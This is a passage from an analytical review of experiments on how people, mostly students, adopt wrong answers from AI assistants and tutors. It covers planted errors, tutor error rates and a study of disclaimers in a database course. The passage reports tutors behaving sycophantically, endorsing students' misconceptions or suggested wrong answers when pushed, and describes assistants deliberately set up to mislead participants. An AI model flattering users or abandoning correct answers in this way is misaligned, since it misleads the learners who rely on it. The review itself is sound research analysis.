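Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and instead saw a one-line hint in the chat window stating that the correct answer was X, with no reasons. Across all the fifth questions in that experiment, 17% of these students switched, compared with 42% of those who talked with the assistant. The arguments therefore had a large effect beyond that of an AI system's recommendation alone. Students were also no more likely to adopt a hint when it was true. On the earlier questions, without feedback, they adopted 25% of the true hints they disagreed with and 32% of the false ones.

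A good record made hints more persuasive, as well as conversations, at least when students got feedback (25% against 6%). The researchers take this as a sign that students mostly learned how often the source was right, rather than developing a special rapport with the assistant over five chats.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the answer their advisor argued for in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with humans. These figures are agreement fractions, which include conversations where the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, so they aren't comparable to the switch fractions in the table. In first conversations where the advisor and participant disagreed, the figures were 83% for GPT-5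 and 50% for humans.

The human advisors were other participants with no special knowledge, whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. The experiment compares GPT-5 with a stranger who has just taken the same quiz, not with a teacher. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. When arguing for a correct answer, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations (one wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), and GPT-5 did so in about 5%. This may be why a perfect record barely made human advisors more persuasive, since people saw their poor reasons as well as their correct answers. Defending a right answer helped human advisors more clearly than it helped GPT-5. In the fifth conversation, humans succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, and the difference was not quite statistically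 significant.

### What the warning can and cannot explain

Students in Experiment 1 were warned that the advisor "may not always be correct" and were also told in the consent form that the study involved some deception.

Jones and colleagues quote the warning only for Experiment 1. They describe the procedures of the other experiments as identical except for listed changes, which don't include removing the warning, so people who talked with an advisor in Experiments 2, 3 and 4 presumably read it too. It is less clear whether the students who saw one-line hints did, because their instructions were worded differently and described the message as "a hint from an experimental AI assistant".

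A warning of this kind does not stop people from adopting wrong answers, even from an assistant that has been wrong every time. Whether it made them do so less often is unknown, because every group received it. In Experiment 1, warned participants followed the always-wrong assistant 61% of the time. If an unwarned group had followed the assistant 80% of the time, the warning would have lowered the rate by 19 points, but it would have had no effect if the unwarned rate had also been 61%.

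Students with and without feedback had the same instructions, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what effect the instructions had. It does show that the warning was no substitute for feedback, because students who had only the warning treated the always-right and always-wrong assistants alike.

### False answers that people could check

Three other projects from 2026 also gave people false advice on purpose. None collected participants' initial answers, so they compared people who had an assistant with people who did not.

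Unlike the students in the Jones experiments, participants in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) could check the answers they were given. In each of three rounds, 917 British and American adults answered three questions about short news and history videos, such as what the thieves dropped during the 2025 Louvre robbery. They could watch the videos, and some could also ask an assistant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third.

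In that third round, people with the assistant who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of the questions right. People without an assistant who had also skipped that part scored 29 percentage points higher on short videos and 32 points higher on longer ones. Among people who had watched the relevant part, the false answers lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

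Participants chose whether to watch, so the 29 and 32 points do not isolate the effect of the false answers. Without an assistant, people watched the relevant part before about three quarters of their answers. With the deceiving assistant, they skipped it for 45% of answers about short videos and 60% of answers about long ones. Those who skipped a video when they had an assistant were probably a different mix of people from the few who skipped it without one.

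Some participants seem to have become suspicious. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceiving. With long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. Most people still did not check, although the longest video lasted less than four minutes. The instructions described the assistant as a tool that had analyzed the videos and could help people find information quickly, and did not mention that it might be wrong. These people can't serve as the unwarned group missing from the Jones experiments, because the tasks, models and participants differ too much. Møller and colleagues stress that their result depends on the two helpful rounds that came first, which is consistent with the 67% in Experiment 3.

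### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Two-option questions force people to answer. In everyday life they can also decide that they don't know, and Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what happens to that choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. (Newer models such as GPT-5.5 answered most of them correctly, so the study doesn't show how often assistants are wrong.)

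In pooled results from three experiments, among people who were not paid for accuracy, those without an assistant answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with one answered 9.2% correctly. With an assistant, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 44% to 3% in Study 1b and also fell by large amounts in the other two experiments. Whether people had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically made little difference.

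The number of right answers fell by two thirds, so the assistant's wrong advice must have replaced correct answers that people would have given on their own. If people had adopted the advice only on questions they would otherwise have left unanswered, the number of right answers would have stayed the same.

Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in Study 2. At most a small part of this rise could come from fewer people declining to answer. People who decline presumably report low confidence, but they gave only 17% of responses in the group without an assistant. Even if all of them had reported zero, the rest would have averaged about 36.

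One objection to the Jones experiments is that students had nothing to lose by being wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of money by giving some participants ten cents for a right answer, taking ten cents for a wrong one, and leaving the payment unchanged for "I don't know", so that answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants asked for advice a little less often and were more accurate (17% compared with 10% in Study 2), but only 2% of responses with the assistant were "I don't know", compared with 21% without it. On those figures, people with the assistant would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 8 cents. Larger sums might have made people more careful.

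### Feedback when the assistant is sometimes right

An assistant that is always wrong is unusual, and feedback soon exposes it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the harder case of an assistant that mixes right and wrong answers. Participants worked through seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which, like the sourdough question, has an obvious answer that is wrong. They could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

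In Shaw and Nave's first study, which had 359 participants, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

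The 79.8% overstates how many people the assistant misled. More than half of the answers from people without it were wrong, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people on these puzzles, so many participants would have given the same answer unaided. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, but it averages over all the puzzles, and people consulted the assistant on only about half of them. The harm was presumably greater on those. It is also unclear from the data whether people scrutinized an answer before adopting it, because someone who checked the reasoning but missed the trick looks the same as someone who copied the answer without reading it.

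The third study, with 450 people, gave some participants a small payment for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the assistant, 42.3% of people with payment and feedback rejected its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% of the others, so more than half still followed them. They also followed its right answers more often, at 92.2% compared with 87.6%. This means they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or at solving the puzzles themselves, since greater wariness alone would have led them to reject more right answers too. On a puzzle without the assistant, people with payment and feedback scored 64.2%, compared with 42.4% for the others. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the study can't show how much each contributed.

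## Whether learners notice planted errors in statistics and mathematics lessons

A learner who adopts a chatbot's wrong answer may have missed the error, or may have found the answer odd and accepted it anyway. The experiments with deliberately wrong assistants mostly recorded what people answered, so they could not distinguish these cases. Two teams studied more directly whether learners notice errors, in experiments they presented at the same conference in July 2025, and their results seem to conflict. In one, learners reported few of a chatbot's errors and did badly on their practice problems. In the other, learners whose feedback was wrong every time still improved.

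### A report button in a statistics lesson

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and put it in an online lesson similar to a Coursera course. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson's topics. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or search the web. Each reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

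Although these learners were encouraged to check more than most are, they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who saw errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% among those who saw none.

The no-error group presumably got correct help from the chatbot, so the gap combines the harm of bad help with the loss of good help. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment also included people with no assistant, and nearly two thirds of the gap between the accurate and inaccurate assistants came from the benefit of the accurate one. The statistics lesson may have been different, but learners would probably have scored below 60% without a chatbot.

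Practice scores also don't distinguish copying from learning, since a learner can copy a wrong answer without coming to believe it. However, Li and colleagues found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can do the work.

### How learners decided whether to check

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict. A learner with a mistaken belief is worse off still, because they will check the chatbot's correct replies and accept the ones that repeat their mistake.

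Other participants assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, especially on topics new to them. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often, but this doesn't show that distrust made them better judges. They may have known more statistics, or they may have reported more replies overall, including correct ones.

Participants with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, but practice scores fell most among women and people with little prior knowledge of statistics. If missed errors alone explained the drops, the same groups should have done worse on both measures. The mismatch may come from small subgroups, or some learners may depend more on the chatbot, so that each missed error lowers their scores more.

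Li suggests that instructors wait to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics, perhaps when they are preparing for a test. This advice fits what participants said about how they checked replies, but the experiment did not test it.

### Reporting an error and noticing one

The researchers could decide which errors the chatbot made, but they could not assign some learners to notice an error and others to miss it. This is one reason to treat the study as a quasi-experiment. Li, Hsu and colleagues had faced a similar problem with software that grades short written answers in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023). They could not make a student write a wrong answer to see what happened when the software marked it right, so they listed other factors that might affect the results, such as the student's confidence and the particular question, and adjusted for them statistically.

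The chatbot study also relied on statistical models to estimate cause and effect, and these can adjust only for what researchers measured. A tired learner, for instance, may miss an error and also get the problem wrong because of tiredness, which would make missed errors look more harmful than they are.

Learners can also notice an error without reporting it. In a real chat from *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, and the student asked whether it should be 12.167. ChatGPT apologized and corrected itself, and the student went on to the next question. In the statistics lesson, this student would have counted as missing the error unless they had also pressed the button.

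The practice scores can be used to estimate the largest share of errors that learners could have noticed, including those they noticed without using the button. Suppose that learners who noticed an error were right 60% of the time, like the no-error group, and that everyone else got the problem wrong. Half of the learners would have had to notice the error for overall accuracy to reach 30%. The real share was probably lower, because some learners who missed an error must have got the problem right anyway, by luck or by ignoring the chatbot. On these assumptions, learners noticed more than 15% of the errors but missed most of them.

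### Improvement from feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. The learners solved twelve mathematics problems in an intelligent tutoring system, software that sets problems and responds to each learner's work. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it. The fourth group received no feedback. For each of three lessons, learners answered the same two questions before and after, and the researchers measured learning as the rise in the average score.

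The groups given accurate feedback and always-wrong feedback both improved significantly, and both improved more than the group given no feedback. The always-wrong group also spent longer on the task and was more confused than the group given no feedback. The more errors learners received, the less accurate they judged the feedback to be. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and thought about it more deeply.

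It is unclear whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, because Steinbach and colleagues make conflicting statements in their published abstract. They first report that the always-wrong group rated its feedback more useful than the other two groups rated theirs, and then that perceived usefulness "declined with more hallucinations". The second statement seems more likely to be right, because they go on to contrast the falling ratings with the learning gains.

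The proposed explanation, that learners gained because they noticed the errors, is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback as inaccurate. If noticing errors produced the learning, these learners should have gained more from always-wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to the gains. This isn't decisive, because people who start with high scores have less room to improve. The extra time is also hard to interpret, because the group without feedback had less to read.

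A simpler possible explanation for why the wrong feedback helped is that much of it could have been right. An explanation with an arithmetic slip can still show the correct method. *Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer.

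Explanations may also matter less than they seem to. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that neither general nor personalized explanations reliably worked better than showing students the correct answer. If a correct explanation adds little to learning, an error in it can't reduce learning by much. In the same study, students learned more when an AI tutor questioned them after each mistake until they reached the right answer, and they spent nearly twice as long practicing. That fits the idea that effort helps, although these students had a tutor's guidance and the always-wrong group did not.

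### Constant errors and occasional ones

The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to. A learner whose feedback is always wrong has many chances to become suspicious. Suppose the chance of noticing any one error is 15%, as in the reports from the statistics lesson, and each chance is independent. The chance of noticing at least one error is then 62% over six errors and 86% (1 − 0.85¹²) over twelve.

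Noticing one error might make a learner read everything else more carefully. This could explain why Steinbach and colleagues report significant gains for the always-wrong group but not for the half-wrong group, where errors were mixed with good feedback. But with only about 63 learners in each group, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are evidence against the idea, because students who resisted some of an assistant's false claims still followed it in the last conversation unless they had received ground-truth feedback.

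The lessons also differed in when learners could get help. Feedback comes after an attempt, so learners can compare it with their own working, but in the statistics lesson they could ask the chatbot before they had an answer. Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when people had tried the problem first, though those explanations were not deliberately wrong.

Steinbach's team also used identical questions before and after each lesson. Familiarity alone can't explain the gains, because the group without feedback saw the repeated questions too. But a learner who keeps thinking about a question may solve it the second time without being able to solve a new one. In the autograder study, Li, Hsu and colleagues slightly changed the problems for the second round, which better tests whether students learned something they could use elsewhere.

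The statistics lesson is probably closer to everyday use, because ordinary assistants are also wrong only some of the time. The mathematics experiment does show that wrong feedback can be better than no feedback, at least on questions learners have already seen.

### How noticing an error relates to changing an answer

What an error does to an answer depends on what the learner thought beforehand:

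| Learner's answer before the advice | Error unnoticed | Error noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | May switch to the wrong answer, or keep the right one by ignoring the advice | Keeps the right answer |
| The same mistake as the assistant | Keeps the mistake, perhaps with more confidence | Has a chance to correct it |
| A different mistake | May swap one mistake for another, or change nothing | May rework the problem |
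| None | May adopt the error | May look elsewhere |

An unnoticed error can change a learner's answer, confirm an existing mistake or have no effect. Only a changed answer counts as a switch.

In the autograder study, students in an introductory computer science course described in plain English what pieces of Python code did, and software marked their descriptions right or wrong. Students learned less when the software marked a wrong description as right, largely because they did not notice the error. Many skimmed or skipped the rest of the feedback, even though it always included model answers and a labeled diagram. Students also seemed reluctant to admit a mistake once the software had marked them right.

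Higher-performing students detected these planted errors less often than weaker students, and their learning suffered more. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that these students may have been more confident in their wrong answers.

A low switch fraction doesn't prove that learners detected errors, either. In the made-up statistics class, students ended up with the right answer in 3 of the 20 cases of wrong advice. With only two options, anyone who knew the advice was wrong would have chosen the other answer. Students therefore detected at most 3 errors, and possibly none, since the 3 who kept their answers may not have read the advice. If neither those 3 nor the 7 who switched had read it, no student would have moved to a wrong answer, even though nobody had detected an error.

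In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback rejected most of the false one-line hints they disagreed with, but they rejected true ones at least as often.

Students can also see errors where there are none. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students often appealed the software's marks even when their answers were wrong. In another study they cite, students overestimated how often such software marked right answers wrong, and many did not realize that it also marked wrong answers right. Studies that count reported errors should therefore count false alarms too. Asking learners to point to the mistake would be better still, since a person who merely distrusts the chatbot could not do that.

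### How often AI tutors make mistakes

A tutor can state something false or misjudge a student's work. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, distinguishes two kinds of misjudgment. In a "missed error", the chatbot accepts a wrong answer, such as telling a student who wrote 7 × 8 = 54 that this is exactly right. In a "false error", it rejects a correct answer, such as a valid proof that differs from the model solution.

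Published error rates vary enormously, partly because researchers count different things:

| AI system and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, mathematics in UK classrooms | Draft messages with factual errors | 5 of 3,617 (0.1%) |
| GPT-4, university statistics mock exam | Feedback texts with at least one error | 167 of 2,389 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2, questions from a computer science lecture | Questions without a fully correct answer | 29% on average |
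| Gemini, children's programming tasks | Replies that missed an error, out of those where there was one | 371 of 555 (67%) |

The LearnLM figure comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in which human tutors supervised a Google model for education and could edit its messages. The tutors flagged the errors. In one, the model wrote 2 in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor corrected it to 3. In another, the model put a Chinese word for "triangle" in the middle of an English sentence.

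In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children shared their screens with Google's Gemini while they built programs in Scratch, a language made of colored blocks. Researchers classified 1,170 of its replies from classrooms. Where a child's program contained an error, Gemini clearly identified it in 151 replies, hinted at it in 33 and missed it in 371. In another 48 replies, it diagnosed errors that did not exist. In one reply, it told a child the blocks were now nested correctly when they were not.

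Gemini could miss the same mistake in several replies, so the 67% doesn't mean that it missed two thirds of the children's mistakes. It did much better in a small pilot, where it missed the error in 8 of 45 such replies. The contrast with LearnLM is less surprising than it looks, because a tutor that moves on without mentioning a pupil's mistake has stated nothing false, so its reply can pass a check for factual errors.

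AI tutors seem to give less reliable feedback when students' answers are wrong. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined GPT-4's feedback on a mock exam that 70 students took at the University of Munich in January 2024. Although the model had the correct solutions, about 11% of its feedback on wrong answers contained errors, compared with under 3% of its feedback on right ones.

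Newer models have a similar weakness. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, on single steps in logic proofs. The models almost always recognized the best step but too often accepted wrong steps and rejected valid ones that took a longer route. Giving them the full expert solution did not solve the problem. Language models simulated the students, so the errors may differ from those of real learners. All seven models are also less capable than the best models of late 2026.

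### Errors that are hard to see

Herklotz and colleagues divide the mistakes in GPT-4's feedback into those that students could easily notice and those they could hardly identify. In ten cases, the model rejected the answer "0.3021 euros" because the solution was "30 cents". Most students would notice this mistake, although it might unsettle someone who was already unsure. In its feedback on a question about dogs and cats, GPT-4 mentioned birds and fish.

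Students would find it much harder to notice that GPT-4 had explained an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, as if it were nominal, with unordered categories. In 30 feedback texts, GPT-4 also treated a variable that recorded only whether a household had children as the number of children. A student can't catch an error like that by comparing notes with a classmate who received the same wrong explanation. In the end-of-course survey, 93% rated the feedback as useful.

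Errors are also hard to notice when they match what students already believe. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 70 multiple-choice questions from a lecture on visual data analysis. Depending on the instructions, GPT-5.2 answered 50% to 66% of them fully correctly without the lecture slides and 81% to 87% with them. Its most frequent wrong choice matched the students' most frequent wrong choice 55.5% of the time on average, compared with 23.6% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. Better models make fewer errors, but on these questions their errors were more like the students' own. This may not hold generally, because an earlier study cited in the paper found more overlap in smaller models.

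Longer answers can make errors harder to notice. When Li and colleagues later tested a less wordy statistics chatbot, learners became better at detecting logical errors.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, because there is no false statement to question. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them advice from GPT-4. They had deleted a key planning step from each piece of advice. They told participants that AI systems can make mistakes, and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but missed key information. Participants chose how much to rely on the advice, so some of those who used it may have been less careful planners to begin with. A second experiment assigned the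 advice at random and found that seeing it made people more confident in both the AI system and their own planning.

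## Disclaimers from a chatbot tutor in a university database course

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo and colleagues, was an early attempt to compare people who read a warning with people who did not, which none of the experiments described so far set out to do. It took place in an upper-year introduction to databases at a Canadian university in March and April 2024. Of the 219 students on the course, 199 completed the assignment, which earned them bonus marks. All but 11 of those talked to the tutor, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.

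Before the experiment, the students rated their familiarity with chatbots at 5.6 out of 7 on average, but their trust in the accuracy of chatbots' answers at only 3.2.

### The disclosures and the disclaimers

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a language model before the conversation starts. Users don't normally see it, but it affects every reply. This tutor's system prompt described the class and the assignment, explained how to guide students through a problem, and listed topics to avoid.

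Students read one of three randomly chosen texts just after receiving the link to the tutor. Some read the full system prompt, others a short summary of the tutor's goals and restrictions, and the rest an unrelated text about education. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds.

About half of the students also saw a disclaimer at the end of every reply. GPT-4 wrote these disclaimers, following an instruction the researchers added to the system prompt. The instruction began "End each response with a disclaimer mentioning your limitations as a language model". One disclaimer was "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

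This is an easy way to add disclaimers, but it means the two groups used tutors with slightly different instructions. GPT-4 may have answered more cautiously in general when it had to mention its limitations. If so, the disclaimers alone would not explain a difference between the groups.

The students were divided into six groups of about 33. Each group read one of three texts and either saw disclaimers or did not. Bo and colleagues compared the roughly 100 students who saw disclaimers with the roughly 100 who did not, regardless of which text they had read. The researchers acknowledge that the class was too small to show whether disclaimers worked better alongside one text than another.

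### Why the tutor did badly on the question

The experiment centers on the first question of the assignment, which was about how a database handles several users changing the same data at once. Students could choose more than one of five options, which included "None of these". They answered alone and rated their confidence, and then could revise their answer with the tutor's help.

Bo and colleagues did not intend the tutor to mislead students. The instructors had approved the question and used it in earlier years, but the tutor gave many students poor explanations. Scores on the question, which was worth one mark, fell by an average of 0.10, while students' confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 on a seven-point scale.

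Bo and colleagues blame the format of the question and the way students asked about it. Students sent messages like "is option c correct?", and language models are prone to sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Later tests on related models support part of this explanation. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models 14,042 exam questions, sometimes adding a suggestion such as "Is it C?". Accuracy fell when the suggested answer was wrong and rose when it was right. The difference in accuracy between these two cases was up to 30 percentage points for the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, and 8 points for GPT-4o. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the wrong option C a probability of 21% with no suggestion and 99% when the prompt suggested C.

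Questions with several right answers were also hard for models of that period. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 such questions, in subjects including law and biomedicine. GPT-4 picked exactly the right set of options 39.5% of the time, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, did so 41.8% of the time. Most models picked too few options. When the researchers gave three of the models the number of correct answers, their average rose from 33% to 54%, so part of the difficulty was determining how many options to pick.

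The option "None of these" may have made things worse. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on exam questions after replacing the correct option with "None of the above", and their scores dropped by 30% to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went from 90% to 60%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, the models did about as well as before. This weakness would therefore have affected the database question mainly if "None of these" was the right answer.

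Sycophancy alone does not explain why scores fell. If a student had ticked C and the tutor agreed, the student would have kept C and become more confident. For scores to fall, students had to drop right options or add wrong ones. That could happen if they asked about each option in turn and the tutor said yes too often, or if the tutor got the database theory wrong. Sycophancy explains the rise in confidence more easily, because the tutor probably told many students they were right.

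Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues later tested the effect of sycophancy directly in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025). Twenty-four students with little experience of machine learning tried to fix two faulty programs, one with a chatbot set up to endorse their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Students did worse with the agreeable chatbot and spent more time following unhelpful advice, but 71% noticed no difference between the two chatbots. A general reminder to check the chatbot's answers may not help much when a learner doesn't sense that anything is wrong.

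### Counting changed options

To estimate how much the tutor influenced students, Bo and colleagues counted the options each student changed between the initial answer and the final one. The average was 1.16. (They give four as the maximum for this five-option question, so they presumably did not count "None of these" separately.)

The count is easy to make, and it picks up partial changes that a switch fraction would treat the same as a completely new answer. But it says little about whether the changes were good. Suppose the right answer to a question is B and D, and each tick added or removed counts as one change:

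| Student | Initial answer | Final answer | Options changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | B | B and D | 1 | Becomes fully right |
| Ben | B and D | B | 1 | Is no longer fully right |
| Chloe | A | C | 2 | Is wrong both times |

Ana and Ben get the same count, although the change helped one and hurt the other. Chloe seems twice as influenced as either, but her answer is no better or worse than before. Bo and colleagues could not have used RAIR and RSR instead, because this tutor had a different conversation with each student.

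The count also includes changes that students would have made anyway. All the students had access to the tutor, so there was no comparison group to show how often students revise this question on their own. *Beyond the Bubble* (2026), a study of how students revise multiple-choice answers, provides a rough baseline of 5.5% of answers changed. In the database course, about 61% of students changed at least one option on a single question. The question was hard, and having several answers gave students more opportunities to make a change, but the difference is so large that the tutor probably prompted most of the changes.

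The direction of the changes supports the same conclusion. The database students lost marks by changing their answers, whereas students in *Beyond the Bubble* gained slightly. Half of the changes in that study were from wrong to right, and only 17% were from right to wrong.

### Results with and without disclaimers

| | With disclaimers | Without disclaimers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
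| Average number of options changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Students who changed nothing | 42% | 36% | – |
| Change in confidence in the topic (1 to 7) | −0.44 | −0.72 | 0.24 |
| Average words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | 0.03 |

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the disclaimers had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the disclaimers changed only the length of students' messages. Ratings of the tutor's helpfulness, trust in its answers and willingness to use it again did not differ significantly.

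Students became more confident in their answer to the first question, but by the end of the experiment they were less confident that they understood locking protocols, the subject of the assignment.

Bo and colleagues suggest that students who saw disclaimers wrote more because they were adding explanations and details, which would be a good sign. But message length is weak evidence for this, since pasting in the question also makes a message longer. The result could also be due to chance, because they compared the two groups on at least seven outcomes. If disclaimers affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷).

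In one printed conversation, a student who saw disclaimers questioned the tutor's first answer. Bo and colleagues regard this as desirable because the student was trying to verify the explanation. But a tutor that tends to agree with students is unreliable when asked to check its own answers. Another student complained that the tutor had said one thing and then corrected itself, adding, "im not sure what to believe".

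Newer tutors still have this problem. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with scripted messages from students who held common misconceptions. After the tutor's first reply, the student pushed back with technical jargon from the wrong context, an appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or an emotional appeal ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). Each model endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of its second replies. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to emotional appeals (18.1%), and Claude to jargon (17.9%).

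The 14% is probably too low. The researchers used the same two models as judges and settled cases themselves when the judges disagreed. When they checked a random sample of the cases where the judges agreed, 10 of the 98 replies that both judges had passed were sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the true rate is above 20%. Real students may push back less often or less insistently than the scripted ones, but a student who follows a disclaimer's advice to challenge the tutor could lead it to abandon a correct answer.

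### Whether the disclaimers improved performance

Bo and colleagues write in their abstract that disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" over-reliance. They are less cautious in the discussion, where they state that disclaimers "improved learners' performance on the task" and encourage designers to adopt them as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance.

Both groups did worse after using the tutor than before, so "improved" here means that students lost fewer marks. The 0.09 difference between the groups may also be due to chance. A p-value of 0.06 is barely weaker evidence than one of 0.05, so it doesn't show that the disclaimers did nothing. But with about 100 students in each group, the results are consistent with a benefit anywhere from roughly zero to 0.18 of a mark. The evidence that students changed fewer options is even weaker.

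To compare the two results, it helps to express each as an effect size:

effect size = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation, which measures how much individual students vary, was about 0.33 for scores, so the effect size is 0.09 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.27. For the number of changed options, the effect size is 0.22 ÷ 1.17, or about 0.19. Both are small by the usual conventions, though small effects are common when researchers compare two versions of the same teaching tool.

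Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of students a comparison needs:

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect size²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For an effect of 0.27, the formula gives about 215 students per group. Bo and colleagues used a rank-based test, which typically needs slightly more, so the figure is roughly 220, more than twice as many as they had. An effect of 0.19 would require about 440 per group.

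By the same formula, an experiment with 100 students per group could reliably detect effects of about 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.13 of a mark, or more. Students without disclaimers lost 0.14 of a mark on average, so the experiment was likely to detect a benefit from the disclaimers only if they prevented nearly all of that loss.

This gives some idea of how large a follow-up study should be, but it doesn't make the effect more or less likely to be real. Even 220 students per group may be too few. Naqvi and colleagues warn that published effects from small studies tend to be exaggerated, and they advise against planning a full trial around the effect found in a pilot. Bo and colleagues call their experiment a pilot. If the true effect is 0.2, a trial would need 393 students per group.

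Students with disclaimers changed fewer options, but this accounts for only about a quarter of the difference in scores. The scores and the changed options therefore fit together less well than Bo and colleagues suggest when they interpret the smaller loss as a sign that these students relied less on the tutor's bad advice. Without disclaimers, students lost 0.14 of a mark over an average of 1.26 changes, or about 0.11 per change. At that rate, students with disclaimers would have lost about 0.12 over their 1.04 changes, but they lost only 0.05. If the rest of the difference is not chance, they must have made better changes, perhaps because they checked more carefully or because the tutor gave them better answers.

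### Why this question cannot show under-reliance

If the disclaimers had scared every student into closing the chat window, nobody would have changed an answer and the average score would have stayed the same. The disclaimers would then have looked more successful than they did in the real experiment, because students do best to ignore all of an assistant's advice when it mostly makes their answers worse.

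To test whether disclaimers cause under-reliance, researchers also need questions on which the assistant is right and many students are wrong. Some students may have received good advice on the database question, but the average change in score mixes their gains with other students' losses. The assignment's other three questions don't help, because students could use the tutor from the start, so there was no initial answer to compare with the final one.

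This weakens the argument that developers should adopt disclaimers because they are easy to add. Adding a sentence to each reply could lower students' marks, as the warning did in the made-up statistics class. Whether disclaimers help may also depend on how long people use a tutor. Bo and colleagues expect that the effect may wear off, and in a later online trial, Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users or short interactions.

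### What showing the system prompt changed

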